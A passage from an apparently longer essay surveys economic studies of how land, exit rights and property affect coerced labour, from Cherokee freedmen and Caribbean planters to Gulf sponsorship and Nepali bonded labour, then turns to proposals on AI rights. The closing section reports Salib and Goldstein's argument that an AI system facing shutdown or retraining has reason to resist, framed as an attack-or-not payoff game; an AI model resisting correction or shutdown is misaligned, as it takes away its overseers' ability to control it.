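Two restrictions on Hans Pearson ended at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Elsewhere, a law or treaty changed one condition for some people but not for similar people, which makes its effect easier to identify. Economists have studied such cases for access to land, the freedom to leave an employer and the right to own property. They have mostly measured wages and wealth, because threats seldom appear in old records. Higher pay after workers gain an alternative is only indirect evidence about forced labour, since many employers pay badly without threatening anyone.

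### Free land in the Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee Nation, in what is now north-eastern Oklahoma, allowed slavery and sided with the Confederacy in 1861. In 1866 the US government made it accept its former slaves as citizens. Any Cherokee citizen could claim unused public land by fencing and using it, so the freed people now could too. In the South, reformers proposed giving each freed family "forty acres and a mule", but Congress never adopted the plan.

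*Free Land and Black Property Ownership* (Miller, 2010) uses census records to compare farm ownership in the Cherokee Nation, where Cherokees had held slaves, with ownership in the former Confederate states. In 1880, 67.8 per cent of Black men who headed households in the Nation owned a farm, compared with 70.4 per cent of other men. In the South, Miller estimated the figures at 12.3 and 52.1 per cent. The racial gap was 2.6 percentage points in the Nation and 39.8 in the South, and she links the difference of 37.2 points to free land. Comparing the gaps removes the effect of anything that helped or hurt all farmers in the Nation equally, such as better soil.

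The comparison works only if the two groups started out alike. Cherokee law had barred slaves from owning property, as Southern law generally did, and before the war livestock was worth about the same per head of population in both places. The Cherokees offered land because they had little bargaining power after the war, not out of goodwill. None of their factions had wanted to make the freed people full citizens. In 1885 a lawyer told a Senate committee that the Nation treated its freed people much as Louisiana and Mississippi treated theirs.

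The share of people who worked for others is the most relevant result for the second step, from dependence to forced labour. About 27 per cent of Black men who headed households in the Nation were labourers, compared with 48 per cent in the South. Most of the freed Cherokee slaves had started as sharecroppers, who farm somebody else's land for part of the crop. Once they could claim land, many set up their own farms by the next season. They had apparently worked for landowners because they had no land, although that doesn't show that anyone had forced them.

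The advantage lasted. Miller traced 789 of these freed people to the census of 1900 and found that about 90 per cent of adults in Black farming households in the Nation lived in a family-owned home, compared with 28 per cent in the South. Her later summary of the research, *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (Miller, 2022), reports that Black farmers in the Nation were also more likely to plant fruit trees, which are worth planting only for a farmer who expects to stay. Black adults in the Nation had been less literate than those in the South, but by 1900 they were more literate.

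The main weakness is that the freed people got more than land. Federal officials helped them obtain tools and seed, and stopped white settlers and Cherokees from driving them off their plots. A less generous experiment in the South suggests that this help mattered. In 1866 Congress opened public land in five Southern states to homesteaders, including freed people, but only about 4,000 Black people had applied by October 1869. They had to apply in person, usually in the state capital, and often had to pay a surveyor to find the plot. They then needed animals, seed and enough food to last until the first harvest, and many of the farms failed.

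Miller's result also bears on the first step, from being unable to own to living on others' voluntary support. The Nation held its land in common, and a citizen who fenced a field acquired a right to use it, sell it to another citizen or leave it to an heir. People could live independently on land that belonged to a community, as long as the law protected their use of it. But these farmers also owned their crops and cattle, and a being with a secure right to a field but no right to the corn growing in it would have gained much less.

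### Sugar islands after emancipation

Former slaves in Britain's Caribbean colonies became fully free on 1 August 1838. In many colonies, at least half had left the plantations by early autumn, and wages rose sharply. Ten years later, wages had fallen back to their old level. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, attribute the fall to the planters, who dominated the colonial legislatures, courts and police.

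The planters owned the cottages and garden plots that former slaves used. If a worker left mid-season or refused the harvest hours, which could reach 90 a week, a planter could evict him and destroy his crops. Colonial governments kept public land off the market or sold it only in large lots, and stopped villagers from pooling money to buy and divide an estate. A magistrate could jail someone for setting foot on an abandoned plantation. Some colonies also paid to bring in indentured labourers from India, which pushed wages down.

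These methods worked much better on some islands than on others. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, a summary by the same economists, contrasts flat Barbados with its mountainous neighbour St Vincent. At emancipation, more than 95 per cent of Barbados belonged to plantations, while 70 per cent of St Vincent was unsold Crown land. Freed people on St Vincent could farm in the hills, legally or not, but those on Barbados had nowhere to go. If they refused plantation work, the planter evicted them, and if they wouldn't leave their plots, constables arrested them for squatting. The farmer gives the being much the same choice when he tells it to work or leave.

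Between 1838 and 1913 the London price of sugar fell by about three-quarters. Wages would normally fall too, but across the 14 colonies that Dippel and colleagues studied, the two were unrelated. Their explanation is that cheap sugar also weakened the planters, whose power they measure by sugar's share of a colony's exports. From 944 annual wage records, they estimate that

ln w = −0.44N + 0.19 ln p + a constant for each colony,

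where w is the daily wage of a farm worker, N is sugar's share of exports (from 0 to 1) and p is the price of sugar. Over the period ln p fell by 1.27, which lowers ln w by 0.24 and so cuts wages by about a fifth. That is the estimated effect in colonies that went on exporting almost nothing but sugar. Where sugar disappeared, N fell from 1 to 0, which raises ln w by 0.44. The two effects together raise it by 0.20, so wages there rose by about a fifth. The number of people sent to prison each year, relative to the population, also fell in these colonies, by about half the average rate.

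Planters could slow the decline of sugar by buying machinery or importing workers, and either might affect wages directly. Dippel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the decline that they could predict from hurricanes and the land's suitability for sugar cane. The estimates hardly changed. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes ruined the plantations and many planters abandoned their land. Within 20 years, wages there relative to those in Barbados had grown to about 2.7 times their earlier level.

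The size of the effect is uncertain. According to the VoxEU summary, halving the planters' economic power raised wages by 60 per cent, but the equation above implies only about 25 per cent. The prison figures are crude, because they include thieves and rioters as well as squatters, and they miss evictions. At least in Grenada, though, two-thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved planters' attempts to control labour. Plantation closures both weakened the planters and left empty land for people to farm, so it is hard to tell how much of the wage rise came from less coercion and how much from more land.

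That last uncertainty matters less for the second step, because either change gave workers somewhere else to go. This is the best evidence among these studies that dependence and coercion occur together outside slavery. It also suggests that each causes the other. The planters used their workers' lack of land to make them work, and used the law to keep them from getting land. Arthur Lewis, an economist from St Lucia, observed in 1954 that plantation owners with influence in government often forced peasants off their land, because workers who can earn more on their own farms demand higher wages.

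Many former slaves eventually got land. In Jamaica, the number of small freeholds grew from 2,114 in 1838 to almost 112,000 in 1890, and there may have been 40,000 squatters by the mid-1860s. The squatters improved their position without owning their land, but they owned what they grew. Most freeholders had bought their plots with money that was legally theirs.

### Penalties for changing employers

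After the Civil War, cotton planters, railways and coal companies sent agents into the South to recruit freed people, according to Trudeau's *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration*. Southern legislatures responded by making it a crime, called "enticement", to offer a job to someone already under contract to another employer. These workers could still look for a new job, but anyone who offered them one risked a fine.

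In *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, Naidu (2010) estimated that raising these fines by $13, or about a tenth, made Black sharecroppers 12 per cent less likely to move and lowered daily farm wages by about a cent. It also reduced how much Black workers gained from each extra year of experience. A sharecropper usually improved his terms by getting a better offer, which he could accept or use to bargain with his landlord, so he had less bargaining power if other planters were afraid to approach him.

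These effects are small, but so was the change in the fine. We can't infer from them what would have happened if a state had abolished the offence, because the first $100 of a fine may have a quite different effect from another $13. A legislature may also have raised the fine because workers were already leaving in large numbers, in which case a simple comparison would understate the fine's effect. One of Naidu's sources was a set of work histories from a single Arkansas county, which may not have been typical.

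In Britain until 1875, an employee who broke a contract under the Master and Servant law committed a crime and could go to prison. Suppose a miner has agreed to work for a year at 20 shillings a week. The price of coal rises, and a nearby pit offers him 25. If he leaves, his employer can have him prosecuted, so he will probably stay at 20. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, found in county records that when demand rose for textiles, iron or coal, prosecutions rose in the places that produced them.

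Parliament then repealed the criminal penalties. Wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been common than where they had been rare, and wages began to respond more to demand for labour. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues independently reproduced all the original regression tables in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*.

But Parliament also legalised peaceful picketing in 1875, which may have helped workers in the same industrial counties. Naidu and Yuchtman also argue that the old law helped workers in one way, by letting employers offer steadier pay. An employer might keep the miner on at 20 shillings when coal prices fell if he knew the miner couldn't leave when they rose. Some cautious workers may have preferred that bargain, so not everyone who worked under the law was worse off.

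Denmark made the opposite change in 1733, when it tied young rural men to the estates where they lived. In *Monopsony Power and Wages*, Gary, Jensen and colleagues (2022) used estate archives to compare farmhands' wages with those of other workers and found that the restriction greatly reduced farmhands' wages. Comparing them with workers in Scania, across the water in Sweden, gave a similar result. They also found some evidence that the law kept country boys out of apprenticeships in the towns, so it may have limited their later earnings as well as their wages at the time. The change was initiated by landowners, and other policies that favoured them could have contributed to the fall in wages.

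### Migrant workers and their sponsors

Under *kafala*, the sponsorship system in the Gulf states, a migrant may live in the country only while a particular employer sponsors her visa. Traditionally, she couldn't take another job without that employer's consent. If she walked out, the employer could report her for absconding, and the police might detain and deport her. She owned her wages and could send them home, but depended on one employer for permission to stay. Several Gulf governments have since loosened these rules to different degrees.

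In January 2011, the United Arab Emirates began to let many migrants move to a new employer when their contracts ended, without their old employer's consent. Until then, a worker whose employer refused consent generally had to leave the country for six months before taking another job there. In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang compared workers whose contracts ended shortly before the reform with those whose contracts ended shortly after it. They matched government labour records to data from a large payroll company.

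The reform raised the earnings of workers whose contracts ended after it by roughly a tenth. Fewer of these workers left the country, so more changed employers and more also stayed with the employer they had. Many who stayed in their old jobs also earned more, because their employers now had to pay enough to keep them.

After the reform, firms recruited fewer migrants from abroad and paid them less, probably because a new recruit was worth less to a firm that could no longer count on keeping her at low pay. So the average gain for workers already in the country overstates how much the reform helped migrants as a whole.

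The reform tests the second step only in part. It let workers change employers when a contract ended, but not quit partway through. It also left out domestic workers, who live in their employers' homes and often depend on those employers for food as well as a visa. They are the migrants most like the being on the farm, and these data don't cover them. The data measure pay and movement between jobs, not threats, so they can't show how many people were doing forced labour before 2011.

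### Wives who gained the right to own

All these workers could already own their wages. To learn what happens when people gain the right to own property, researchers have studied the American laws that gradually ended coverture. Mississippi passed an early act in 1839, mostly to protect wives' ownership of slaves. Other states followed over several decades, and many passed separate acts that let a wife keep what she earned.

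These laws provide the most direct test available, because they changed whether people who were already legally free could own property. The states acted at different times, so economists can compare women who had gained the right with similar women elsewhere who still lacked it. The change was also fairly specific, since a wife who gained control of her wages in 1860 still had the same husband, and he generally still had a duty to support her.

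In *Human Capital Accumulation and the Expansion of Women's Economic Rights* (2012), Rick Geddes, Dean Lueck and Sharon Tennyson used American census data from 1850 to 1920 and found that girls were more likely to attend school where the law let married women own property and keep their earnings. This agrees with the prediction that people invest less in their skills if somebody else will collect the proceeds. A girl who expects her future husband to take her wages has less reason to learn a trade, and her parents have less reason to pay for it.

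Moshe Hazan, David Weiss and Hosny Zoabi (2019), in *Women's Liberation as a Financial Innovation*, studied how wives' property rights affected what families did with their savings. Under coverture, a wife kept the title to her land but not to her money or shares, so parents who wanted to provide for a daughter had good reason to hold land. As states gave wives property rights, households moved some wealth from land into financial assets. Banks had more to lend, and workers moved from farming into industries that used more machinery. The researchers compared the states as each changed its law and attributed these shifts to the reforms.

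Both studies are harder to interpret because states chose when to reform. A state that was becoming richer and more urban might have reformed its marriage law, built schools and opened banks at about the same time. Comparing the same states before and after their reforms accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for other changes that happened alongside the reform. The early acts also varied a lot. Some gave a wife title to her inheritance and protected it from her husband's creditors, but left him in control of it.

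Neither study provides much evidence about forced labour. Suppose a wife in 1855 does the laundry for her husband's boarding house because he has threatened to stop giving her money for food. After a reform, she takes in washing for the neighbours, keeps the payment and refuses to do the boarding house's laundry. That change would be good evidence for Schwitzgebel's remark, but it wouldn't appear in school attendance figures or a bank's balance sheet. The census might not list her as a worker in 1855, since she wasn't paid.

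Court petitions for separation might be better evidence, if they show how often wives complained, before and after each state's reform, that their husbands made them work. But complaints might rise even as this treatment became less common, because a wife who had gained the right to her own wages could more easily afford a lawyer.

The reforms don't test the first step well either. Wives had a claim to support under coverture, however weak, and most husbands supported them. A study could find that wives became better off when they gained property rights without showing that they had previously lived on goodwill alone.

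### Which condition mattered

The studies of land and exit cover very different places, but in all of them employers paid workers more when the workers had somewhere else to go and less when the law restricted their alternatives. We can't tell from these estimates whether land or exit matters more, because a farm in the Cherokee Nation and a slightly lower fine in Arkansas don't provide comparable amounts of freedom.

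The British case is a problem for the second step. Most workers in 1876 needed a wage as badly as they had in 1874, but an employer could no longer send them to prison for leaving. Repealing the criminal penalties seems to have weakened employers' hold over workers considerably. It should have made little difference if dependence by itself tended to become forced labour, so the case supports the view that forced labour comes mainly from laws against leaving.

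The Caribbean evidence makes that view harder to apply, because planters wrote the laws there to keep people dependent and enforced them less once sugar was no longer profitable. A society that protects its dependent workers from such laws may avoid forced labour, but employers who profit from dependence will have reason to lobby against the protection. Beings that could neither own anything nor vote would find it hard to resist that lobbying.

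Ending one kind of coercion may leave another in place. In *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, Saleh (2024) studied Egypt, where the state forced some local people to work while private owners held slaves. Abolishing slavery in 1877 raised wages but did not reduce the state's use of forced labour. Saleh suggests that the political effects of abolition may explain why. The right to own property would likewise not protect a being from a government that could still order it to work.

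None of these reforms gave the right to own property to people who had no other claim to support, so none tests the whole of Schwitzgebel's remark. Russia's 1848 decree came closer in one respect, because it let serfs buy land in their own names while they remained bound to their lords. A historian could compare estates where serfs bought land with estates where they didn't, and see whether the buyers did less forced work afterwards. But serfs needed their lords' consent to buy, and the lords who gave it may have been more lenient already.

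## Field experiments and surveys among dependent workers

Old wage records seldom show what threats employers made, but researchers can ask living workers. They can also give an asset to randomly chosen poor people and see whether the recipients keep working for others.

### Cows in Bangladesh

In poor Bangladeshi villages, women without land or animals mostly work as maids or field hands, while wealthier women keep cows. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, runs a programme that gives livestock to the poorest women. *Labor Markets and Poverty in Village Economies* (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2017) tested it in 1,309 villages. The researchers randomly picked 20 of 40 local BRAC offices to start in 2007, while the other 20 waited until after 2011.

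Villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, and BRAC officers then chose the eligible women, who came from the poorest 6 per cent of households. The researchers followed 6,732 of these women, along with thousands of better-off households. At the start, 93 per cent of the poorest women could not read, and only 7 per cent of their households owned any land. Employers hired nearly all of the maids and field hands by the day. Field work paid $0.34 an hour and maid work $0.27, while women who kept livestock earned about $0.72, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

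Each woman could choose from a range of assets worth about $560, and all chose livestock, usually including a cow. BRAC spent about the same amount on training and home visits over two years, and paid an allowance for the first 40 weeks. It encouraged the women to keep the animals for two years, and they could sell them after that.

Four years after the programme began, women in the villages that received it spent 415 more hours a year on livestock than women in the other villages. They spent 117 fewer hours working as maids, a drop of 26 per cent. Their field work fell by 46 hours, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The women worked 17 per cent more hours in total and earned 21 per cent more. They were also more likely to rent land, which the programme had not given them.

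Wages rose even for women who were too well off to qualify and had received nothing. Their pay was 9 per cent higher for field work and 11 per cent higher for work as maids than in the other villages. Bandiera and colleagues attribute this to a labour shortage, because the poorest women were offering less work. This agrees with the Caribbean evidence that employers pay more when workers have something else to do. But a shortage of maids would raise their pay even if none had become more willing to refuse an order.

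The women kept most of their casual work. The reduction of 163 hours a year was less than a quarter of the roughly 725 hours that similar women in the other villages did. Perhaps they didn't mind the rest. They may also have had little choice, because the animals added only about $115 a year to their earnings, and women in the other villages earned about $411 from all their work. To find out which jobs they would do willingly, an experimenter would have to give them enough to live on without a wage.

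### Too little to escape

The programme helped some women much more than others, with consumption gains near the top of the range about ten times those near the bottom. In *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation based on data that followed 6,000 of the poorest households over 11 years. They compared women who had owned slightly different amounts before the transfer.

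Households whose assets were above a certain threshold after the transfer built up more and moved from casual labour into running small livestock businesses. Those that started below it lost assets. Balboni and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that these households "slide back into poverty".

Suppose the threshold is 600 and the transfer is worth 560. A woman who already had 60 now has 620. Her cow earns enough for her to buy a second one, and after that she can turn down the worst jobs. Her neighbour, who may be just as capable, had only 20, so she now has 580. She can't keep her cow healthy and also feed her family through the lean season, so she sells it and goes back to cleaning other people's houses.

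BRAC randomized which villages it helped first, but not how much each woman already owned. A woman who had saved 60 may have been more enterprising than one who had saved 20, which could explain part of the difference. If the threshold is real, though, a modest gift can leave a worker as dependent as before, while a somewhat larger one can end her dependence permanently.

The trial is evidence about lacking property, not about being legally barred from owning it. These women were always allowed to own a cow but could not afford one. If BRAC gave the same cow to a being that cannot own anything, the cow would belong to somebody else, as would a basic income, so the being would never cross the threshold, however large the gift. The being might even be worse off, because it would have more work to do and someone else would sell the milk.

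Only 7 per cent of the poorest households in the study rented cows, even though they could keep what they earned. Bandiera and colleagues think owners were reluctant to rent them out because a cow's output depends on careful feeding, which is expensive to supervise. If the being looked after a borrowed cow in return for meals, the owner would have the same worry, and the being would have less reason than a renter to take care.

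### Wives with a house of their own

A wife who depends on her husband for a home may put up with treatment she would otherwise walk away from. Panda and Agarwal (2005), in *Marital Violence, Human Development and Women's Property Status in India*, examined this by surveying about 500 women in the Indian state of Kerala who were or had been married. According to Agarwal (2007), 34 per cent owned land, a house or both. Of the women surveyed, 36 per cent reported long-term physical violence, such as hitting and kicking, and 65 per cent reported psychological abuse.

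Among women who owned neither land nor a house, 49 per cent reported long-term physical violence, compared with 18 per cent of those who owned only land, 10 per cent of those who owned only a house, and 7 per cent of those who owned both. A house seems to have protected women better than land did, which fits Waldron's argument about needing a place to be. But only about 30 women owned land and no house, so the difference between 18 and 10 per cent depends on a few cases.

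Of the 179 women in the survey who had suffered long-term violence, 43 had left home at some point. Of the women who owned property, 71 per cent had left, compared with 19 per cent of those who did not. More than half of the 43 later went back, and nearly all of the women who returned owned no property. These numbers are small too, since the 71 per cent is only about twelve women, but they fit the idea that women without property stayed because they had nowhere else to live.

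The main problem is selection, because nobody assigned houses to wives at random. A woman whose parents gave her a house could probably also count on them to take her in or confront her husband. A gentle husband may be more willing than a violent one to put the house in his wife's name. Panda and Agarwal adjusted for differences such as education, employment and support from relatives, but they couldn't adjust for a husband's temper before he married. They interviewed the same households again in 2004–05, which can help show whether the property or the violence came first, but not why some women got property and others didn't.

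Changes in the law partly avoid this problem, since a wife doesn't choose when her state reforms its inheritance rules. Several Indian states gave Hindu daughters stronger inheritance rights before the rest of the country did. In *Suicide and Property Rights in India*, Siwan Anderson and Garance Genicot (2015) found that suicides rose among both men and women after these reforms, which they attributed to more conflict at home. When a wife gains the means to refuse her husband, her refusals may provoke him before she becomes safer.

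Violence in a marriage is also different from forced labour. A man may hit his wife because he is jealous or drunk, without wanting any work from her. The Kerala survey supports the idea that property helps people leave someone who mistreats them, which matters for the second step, but it doesn't show how often husbands use a wife's dependence to make her work.

### How employers force people to work

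The most widely used figures on forced labour come from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the ILO, the human rights group Walk Free and the United Nations migration agency, IOM. It estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, about 3.5 in every thousand. The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery* (2026) shows that campaigners were still using the 2021 figures five years later.

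The estimates summarized in Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* rely mainly on household surveys in 68 countries, supplemented by IOM's records of trafficking victims. According to the summary, interviewers spoke to 77,914 people for the surveys on forced labour and forced marriage. The researchers used the ILO's definition of forced labour.

The table gives the share of adults who experienced each kind of coercion. It covers forced labour for private employers, excluding the sex trade.

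| Means of coercion | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Withheld wages | 36.3% |
| Abuse of vulnerability, such as a threat of dismissal | 20.8% |
| Direct threats | 19.3% |
| Financial penalties | 9.6% |
| Manipulated debt | 5.1% |
| Isolation | 4.5% |
| Physical violence | 3.7% |
| Confiscated identity documents | 3.1% |
| Threats of deportation | 2.5% |
| Confinement | 2.2% |
| Deprivation of food, water or sleep | 1.9% |
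| Threats against family | 1.3% |
| Sexual violence | 0.5% |

Withholding wages, the most common method, also helped to keep the strawberry pickers in Greece, but it wouldn't work on a being that has no wages to lose. The obvious alternative for its employer is the second method in the table, exploiting a worker's lack of any other way to live.

The inclusion of that second item in the table is disputed. Following the ILO's legal experts, the ILO, Walk Free and IOM count a threat of dismissal as coercion when an employer uses a worker's lack of alternatives to impose work she would otherwise refuse. Someone who agrees with Nozick might say that an employer who threatens to end a job is only withdrawing an offer, and that some of the people in the second row were therefore not in forced labour. The figures can't settle whether "work or leave" is a threat, because the researchers had to decide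 that before they could count.

Employers seldom used hunger directly. Only 1.9 per cent of these workers reported being deprived of food, water or sleep. More of them, about one in ten, worked involuntarily because the job was a condition of having land or somewhere to live. Some were sharecroppers' wives and children, who had to do housework for the landlord so that the family could stay.

The table is difficult to reconcile with the researchers' claim that most people in forced labour experienced several kinds of coercion at once. The shares add up to only about 111 per cent, so if everyone experienced at least one of these methods, no more than about one person in nine experienced two or more. The surveys may have missed some of the coercion, in which case the true shares would be higher.

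Critics also doubt the totals. The Standard reports that Bukeni Waruzi, of the campaign group Free the Slaves, thinks the global figure is probably too low because many victims never appear in statistics. The researchers admit that they miss many children and many fishers, who may be at sea for months when an interviewer calls. Anne Gallagher, a lawyer and expert on trafficking, has criticised Walk Free's related Global Slavery Index for unclear definitions and for applying results from some countries to others. The survey covered 68 countries, so figures for most of the world's countries have to be estimated from data collected elsewhere.

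The report has a more basic limitation for the second step. It counts people in forced labour but not dependent people who aren't, so it can't show what share of dependent people are forced to work. Its closest evidence is a comparison of migrants with other workers. Nearly 14 in every thousand adult migrant workers were in forced labour for private employers, against about 4 in every thousand other workers. Migrants often depend on one employer for a visa, as they did in the Gulf before its reforms, or fear the police because they have no visa. Their risk was more than three times as high, which looks like a tendency for dependence to lead to forced labour, but about 986 in every thousand were not in forced labour.

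Poverty alone predicts forced labour rather badly. The rate was highest in low-income countries, at 6.3 per thousand people, but high-income countries came next, at 4.4. Africa had the lowest rate of any region and the Arab States the highest. If poverty were enough to produce forced labour, Africa should have had one of the highest rates. Differences in survey quality could explain part of this pattern, but so could the laws that tie migrants to employers in many Arab countries.

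### Nepal's Kamaiya after liberation

About a fifth of the adults in forced labour for private employers were in debt bondage. The Kamaiya system was a long-established form of debt bondage in western Nepal. A family, usually from the Tharu ethnic group, would agree verbally to work for a landlord for a year. The family then borrowed from him to buy food, could not repay, and had to stay. Children often inherited the debt.

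On 17 July 2000, after protests by the labourers, the government declared them free and cancelled their debts. Bhatta reports that an act banning the system followed in January 2002. Many landlords responded by evicting the families, who were legally entitled to keep their houses and part of the land they farmed. The labourers no longer had to work for their landlords, but they had also depended on them for housing, and thousands of people ended up in camps.

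The government promised land to freed families who had none. According to BASE Nepal's *Rehabilitation Status*, the families asked for ten kattha each, and the government offered at most five, about a quarter of a football pitch. A plot that size has room for a house and a vegetable garden but can't support a family, so many of those who received land kept working for others as day labourers.

Some families received land but could not build a house on it. Phulmati Chaudhary told The Kathmandu Post (2019) that her family had received land ten years earlier but none of the money for building, and still lived in a poor hut in a camp. Deuba reports in *26 years after Kamaiya liberation* that by July 2026 the government had issued identity cards to 32,509 families and given land or housing support to 27,021. In Kailali district, 22 families held certificates for land that did not appear in the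 official register. They might struggle to prove their title if someone else claimed the plot.

Simply comparing families with and without government land would be misleading, because officials gave plots to the families who had the least land to begin with. Recipients could therefore look poorer than the rest even if the land had helped them a great deal.

Freedom Fund's *From liberation to livelihood* (2024) compares the Kamaiya with two other groups of formerly bonded farm workers in Nepal. Researchers surveyed 451 households between 2021 and 2023. Only 5 per cent of Kamaiya households had inherited debt, compared with 25 per cent of the Haliya, whom the government freed in 2008, and 34 per cent of the Harawa-Charawa, whom it freed in 2022. The Kamaiya's land may have helped them avoid borrowing, but they also had longer to recover, and the groups differ in caste and region.

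Bonded labour persisted in all three groups. The Freedom Fund found that it was linked to jobs with no wage fixed in advance, and that workers who did receive a wage often got less than the legal minimum. A labourer who doesn't know what he has earned can't tell when he has paid off a loan, and his employer can keep him working by disputing the sum.

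## Artificial minds: arguments, wages and observed systems

The AI systems that Schwitzgebel discusses in *Debatable AI Persons* might be persons or might be ordinary software, whereas nobody doubted that Nepal's bonded labourers were people who needed food. He would prefer that nobody build such systems, but he sees five ways to treat them if somebody does.

By default, the law gives artificial systems no rights. Their owners could use, alter or delete them at will, which would amount to slavery and murder if the systems turned out to be persons. Full rights would avoid that risk, but in an emergency a rescuer would have to save two such systems before one human being, even if the systems were 85 per cent likely to feel nothing. Animal-like rights would forbid cruelty, but people could still put the systems to work and kill them for convenience.

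Credence-weighted rights would give a system with a 15 per cent chance of being a person 15 per cent of a person's standing. Schwitzgebel calls his example of such a system Billy. A rescuer might choose Billies over one human being only if at least seven Billies could be saved, and Billy might pay an 85 per cent tax on all his income. Suppose he earns 100 a day and his computing costs 40. After tax he has 15, so he can't keep running unless someone else pays the other 25.

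Schwitzgebel considers patchy rights more workable. Under this approach, an AI system would have some rights in full and lack others. Free speech might matter a lot to the system and do human beings little harm, but systems that could reproduce easily and also vote could overturn human politics. Both granting and withholding property rights look dangerous. Without property, the system may end up a slave in practice, but a system that was good at trading securities could use unlimited property to gain enormous power. As a compromise, he suggests capping the system's income and wealth at a level he describes as "something generously middle class".

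### A ceiling on wealth

Suppose Billy may now own up to 100,000 and pays no special tax. He still earns 100 a day and spends 40 on computing, so after 100 days he has saved 6,000, enough to keep him running for 150 days without work. Unlike Billy's tax, a ceiling takes nothing from a being that has only just enough to live on. Replacing the tax with a ceiling therefore removes the dependence described in the first step and makes the forced labour predicted in the second less likely.

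Billy would still need the freedom to leave. Schwitzgebel suggests that officials might pause or modify such systems in a much wider range of circumstances than those in which they could detain a human adult. If an employer could start that process by reporting Billy as disobedient, Billy's savings would protect him no better than the right to wages protected freed people under Mississippi's Black Code.

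Copying causes a different problem for a ceiling on ownership. If there are 1,000 copies of Billy and each may own 100,000, together they may own 100 million. If the law treats them all as one being, each has 100, enough for two and a half days of computing. Lawmakers would first have to decide how to count the copies. Schwitzgebel thinks lawmakers could defensibly withhold the right to reproduce, but that helps only if nobody else may copy Billy either.

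### Welfare without wages

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues in *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025) that people concerned about AI systems have borrowed too much from the campaign for animal welfare. Pigs can't bargain or go to court, so they need others to protect them. He expects advanced AI systems to be able to plan, trade and argue a case, which would make them more like human adults, whose well-being depends largely on being free to choose a job, earn money and own things. Adults without these rights have often been slaves or prisoners. Barnett concludes that the default legal status of AI systems is "functionally equivalent to slavery".

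Companies own today's AI systems outright, so if these systems were persons, they would be slaves in law as well as in practice. Because they are owned, they can't be used to test whether dependence turns into slavery when nobody owns the dependent being. Barnett's argument bears on that question only if a legislature ended the ownership of AI systems but still denied them property.

Barnett expects welfare laws alone to fail because an AI system's well-being would depend on other people enforcing them. The history of Queensland's settlements supports him. He suggests letting AI systems own the hardware they run on or choose who operates them. Modern monks own little or nothing but can leave, which suggests that choosing an operator might protect AI systems considerably even without ownership.

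One reader objected that cheap computing would produce many kinds of minds, some more like children or animals than adult workers, and that protection from torture matters more than the right to start a business. Barnett agreed that the most capable systems should not get all the attention, but he expects sophisticated minds to become cheap and common too. The objection holds for any being that couldn't manage property, which would need a guardian, as an infant heir does.

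The preprint *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) defends roughly the arrangement that Barnett opposes. It proposes sorting systems into five tiers by their consciousness, self-awareness and agency. Systems that can suffer would get protections like those for animals, and more advanced ones would remain property under closer oversight. Only the top tier would have civil rights, excluding the rights to vote and reproduce. The preprint argues that the public would accept this sooner than equality, and that the word "slave" would create pressure for reform. But until a system reached the top tier, it would depend on regulators to protect it from owners who profited from its work, and it would have no money or legal standing to challenge a regulator who did nothing.

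### A worker that anyone can copy

Economic rights help a worker only if the work pays. Because software is cheap to copy, one commenter on Barnett's posts doubted that AI workers could earn more than bare subsistence without legal intervention or very strong social norms.

Suppose an hour of Billy's bookkeeping is worth 10 to a client and uses 2 of computing. At first he charges 10 and keeps 8. Then someone starts a second Billy, who does identical work for 9, and a third, who does it for 8. New copies keep arriving as long as the fee more than covers their costs, so it falls until

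w = c + k,

where w is the hourly fee, c is the cost of an hour's computing, and k is the cost of making a copy, spread over the hours it works. If a copy costs 100 to set up and works for 10,000 hours, k is 0.01 and Billy's fee ends up at 2.01. A shortage of human bookkeepers can keep their wages high for years, because new ones need time to grow up and train.

A shortage of computers would not help the copies. If there are only 1,000 machines and an hour's work on each is worth 10, the copies will bid against one another until the hourly rent is close to 10. The owners of the machines collect the gain, and the copies still have almost nothing left. Henry George's prediction about landowners and labourers might come true for the copies, whose numbers can double overnight.

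At that wage, Billy can own property but can never save. He must sell each hour of work to pay for the next hour of computing, so he is propertyless in Widerquist's sense. He would be far better off if he owned his machine, because he would collect the rent as well as the wage, or could stop working for others. Barnett's proposal about hardware would therefore protect him better than the right to a wage, but somebody would have to give him the machine, and each new copy would need its own. A basic income has the same difficulty. The commenter pointed out that anyone could bankrupt the state by creating more recipients, so the state would have to control their number.

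Barnett replied that subsistence wages are not inherently wrong, and that most freed slaves also started with little and had to work for pay. He thought AI workers might earn more for a while, or even indefinitely if regulation made them expensive to create. The history of emancipation gives his comparison mixed support, because freed people who had land in the Cherokee Nation did much better than those without it in the South. To keep wages up, regulation would have to bind companies as well as AI systems. If Billy couldn't copy himself but his developer could sell copies to everyone, his fee would still fall to about 2.

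Low wages would at least weaken the motive for force, as they do in Domar's model. Once free Billies work for the cost of their computing, an employer saves almost nothing by forcing one to work. The motive is strongest earlier, while the work still sells for 10 and the computing costs 2. A company that owns Billy during that period can keep the remaining 8, so it has good reason to oppose any law that would give him that money.

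### Property rights for the sake of human safety

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want AI systems to be able to own property whether or not they can suffer. They are concerned with systems that are as capable as people but have goals their makers didn't intend. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that present law puts these systems and people in conflict. The law lets a company switch off or retrain a system that doesn't do what the company wants, so the system has reason to resist, and people who foresee this have reason to strike first.

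They describe the conflict with invented payoffs. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although each would get more if neither did.

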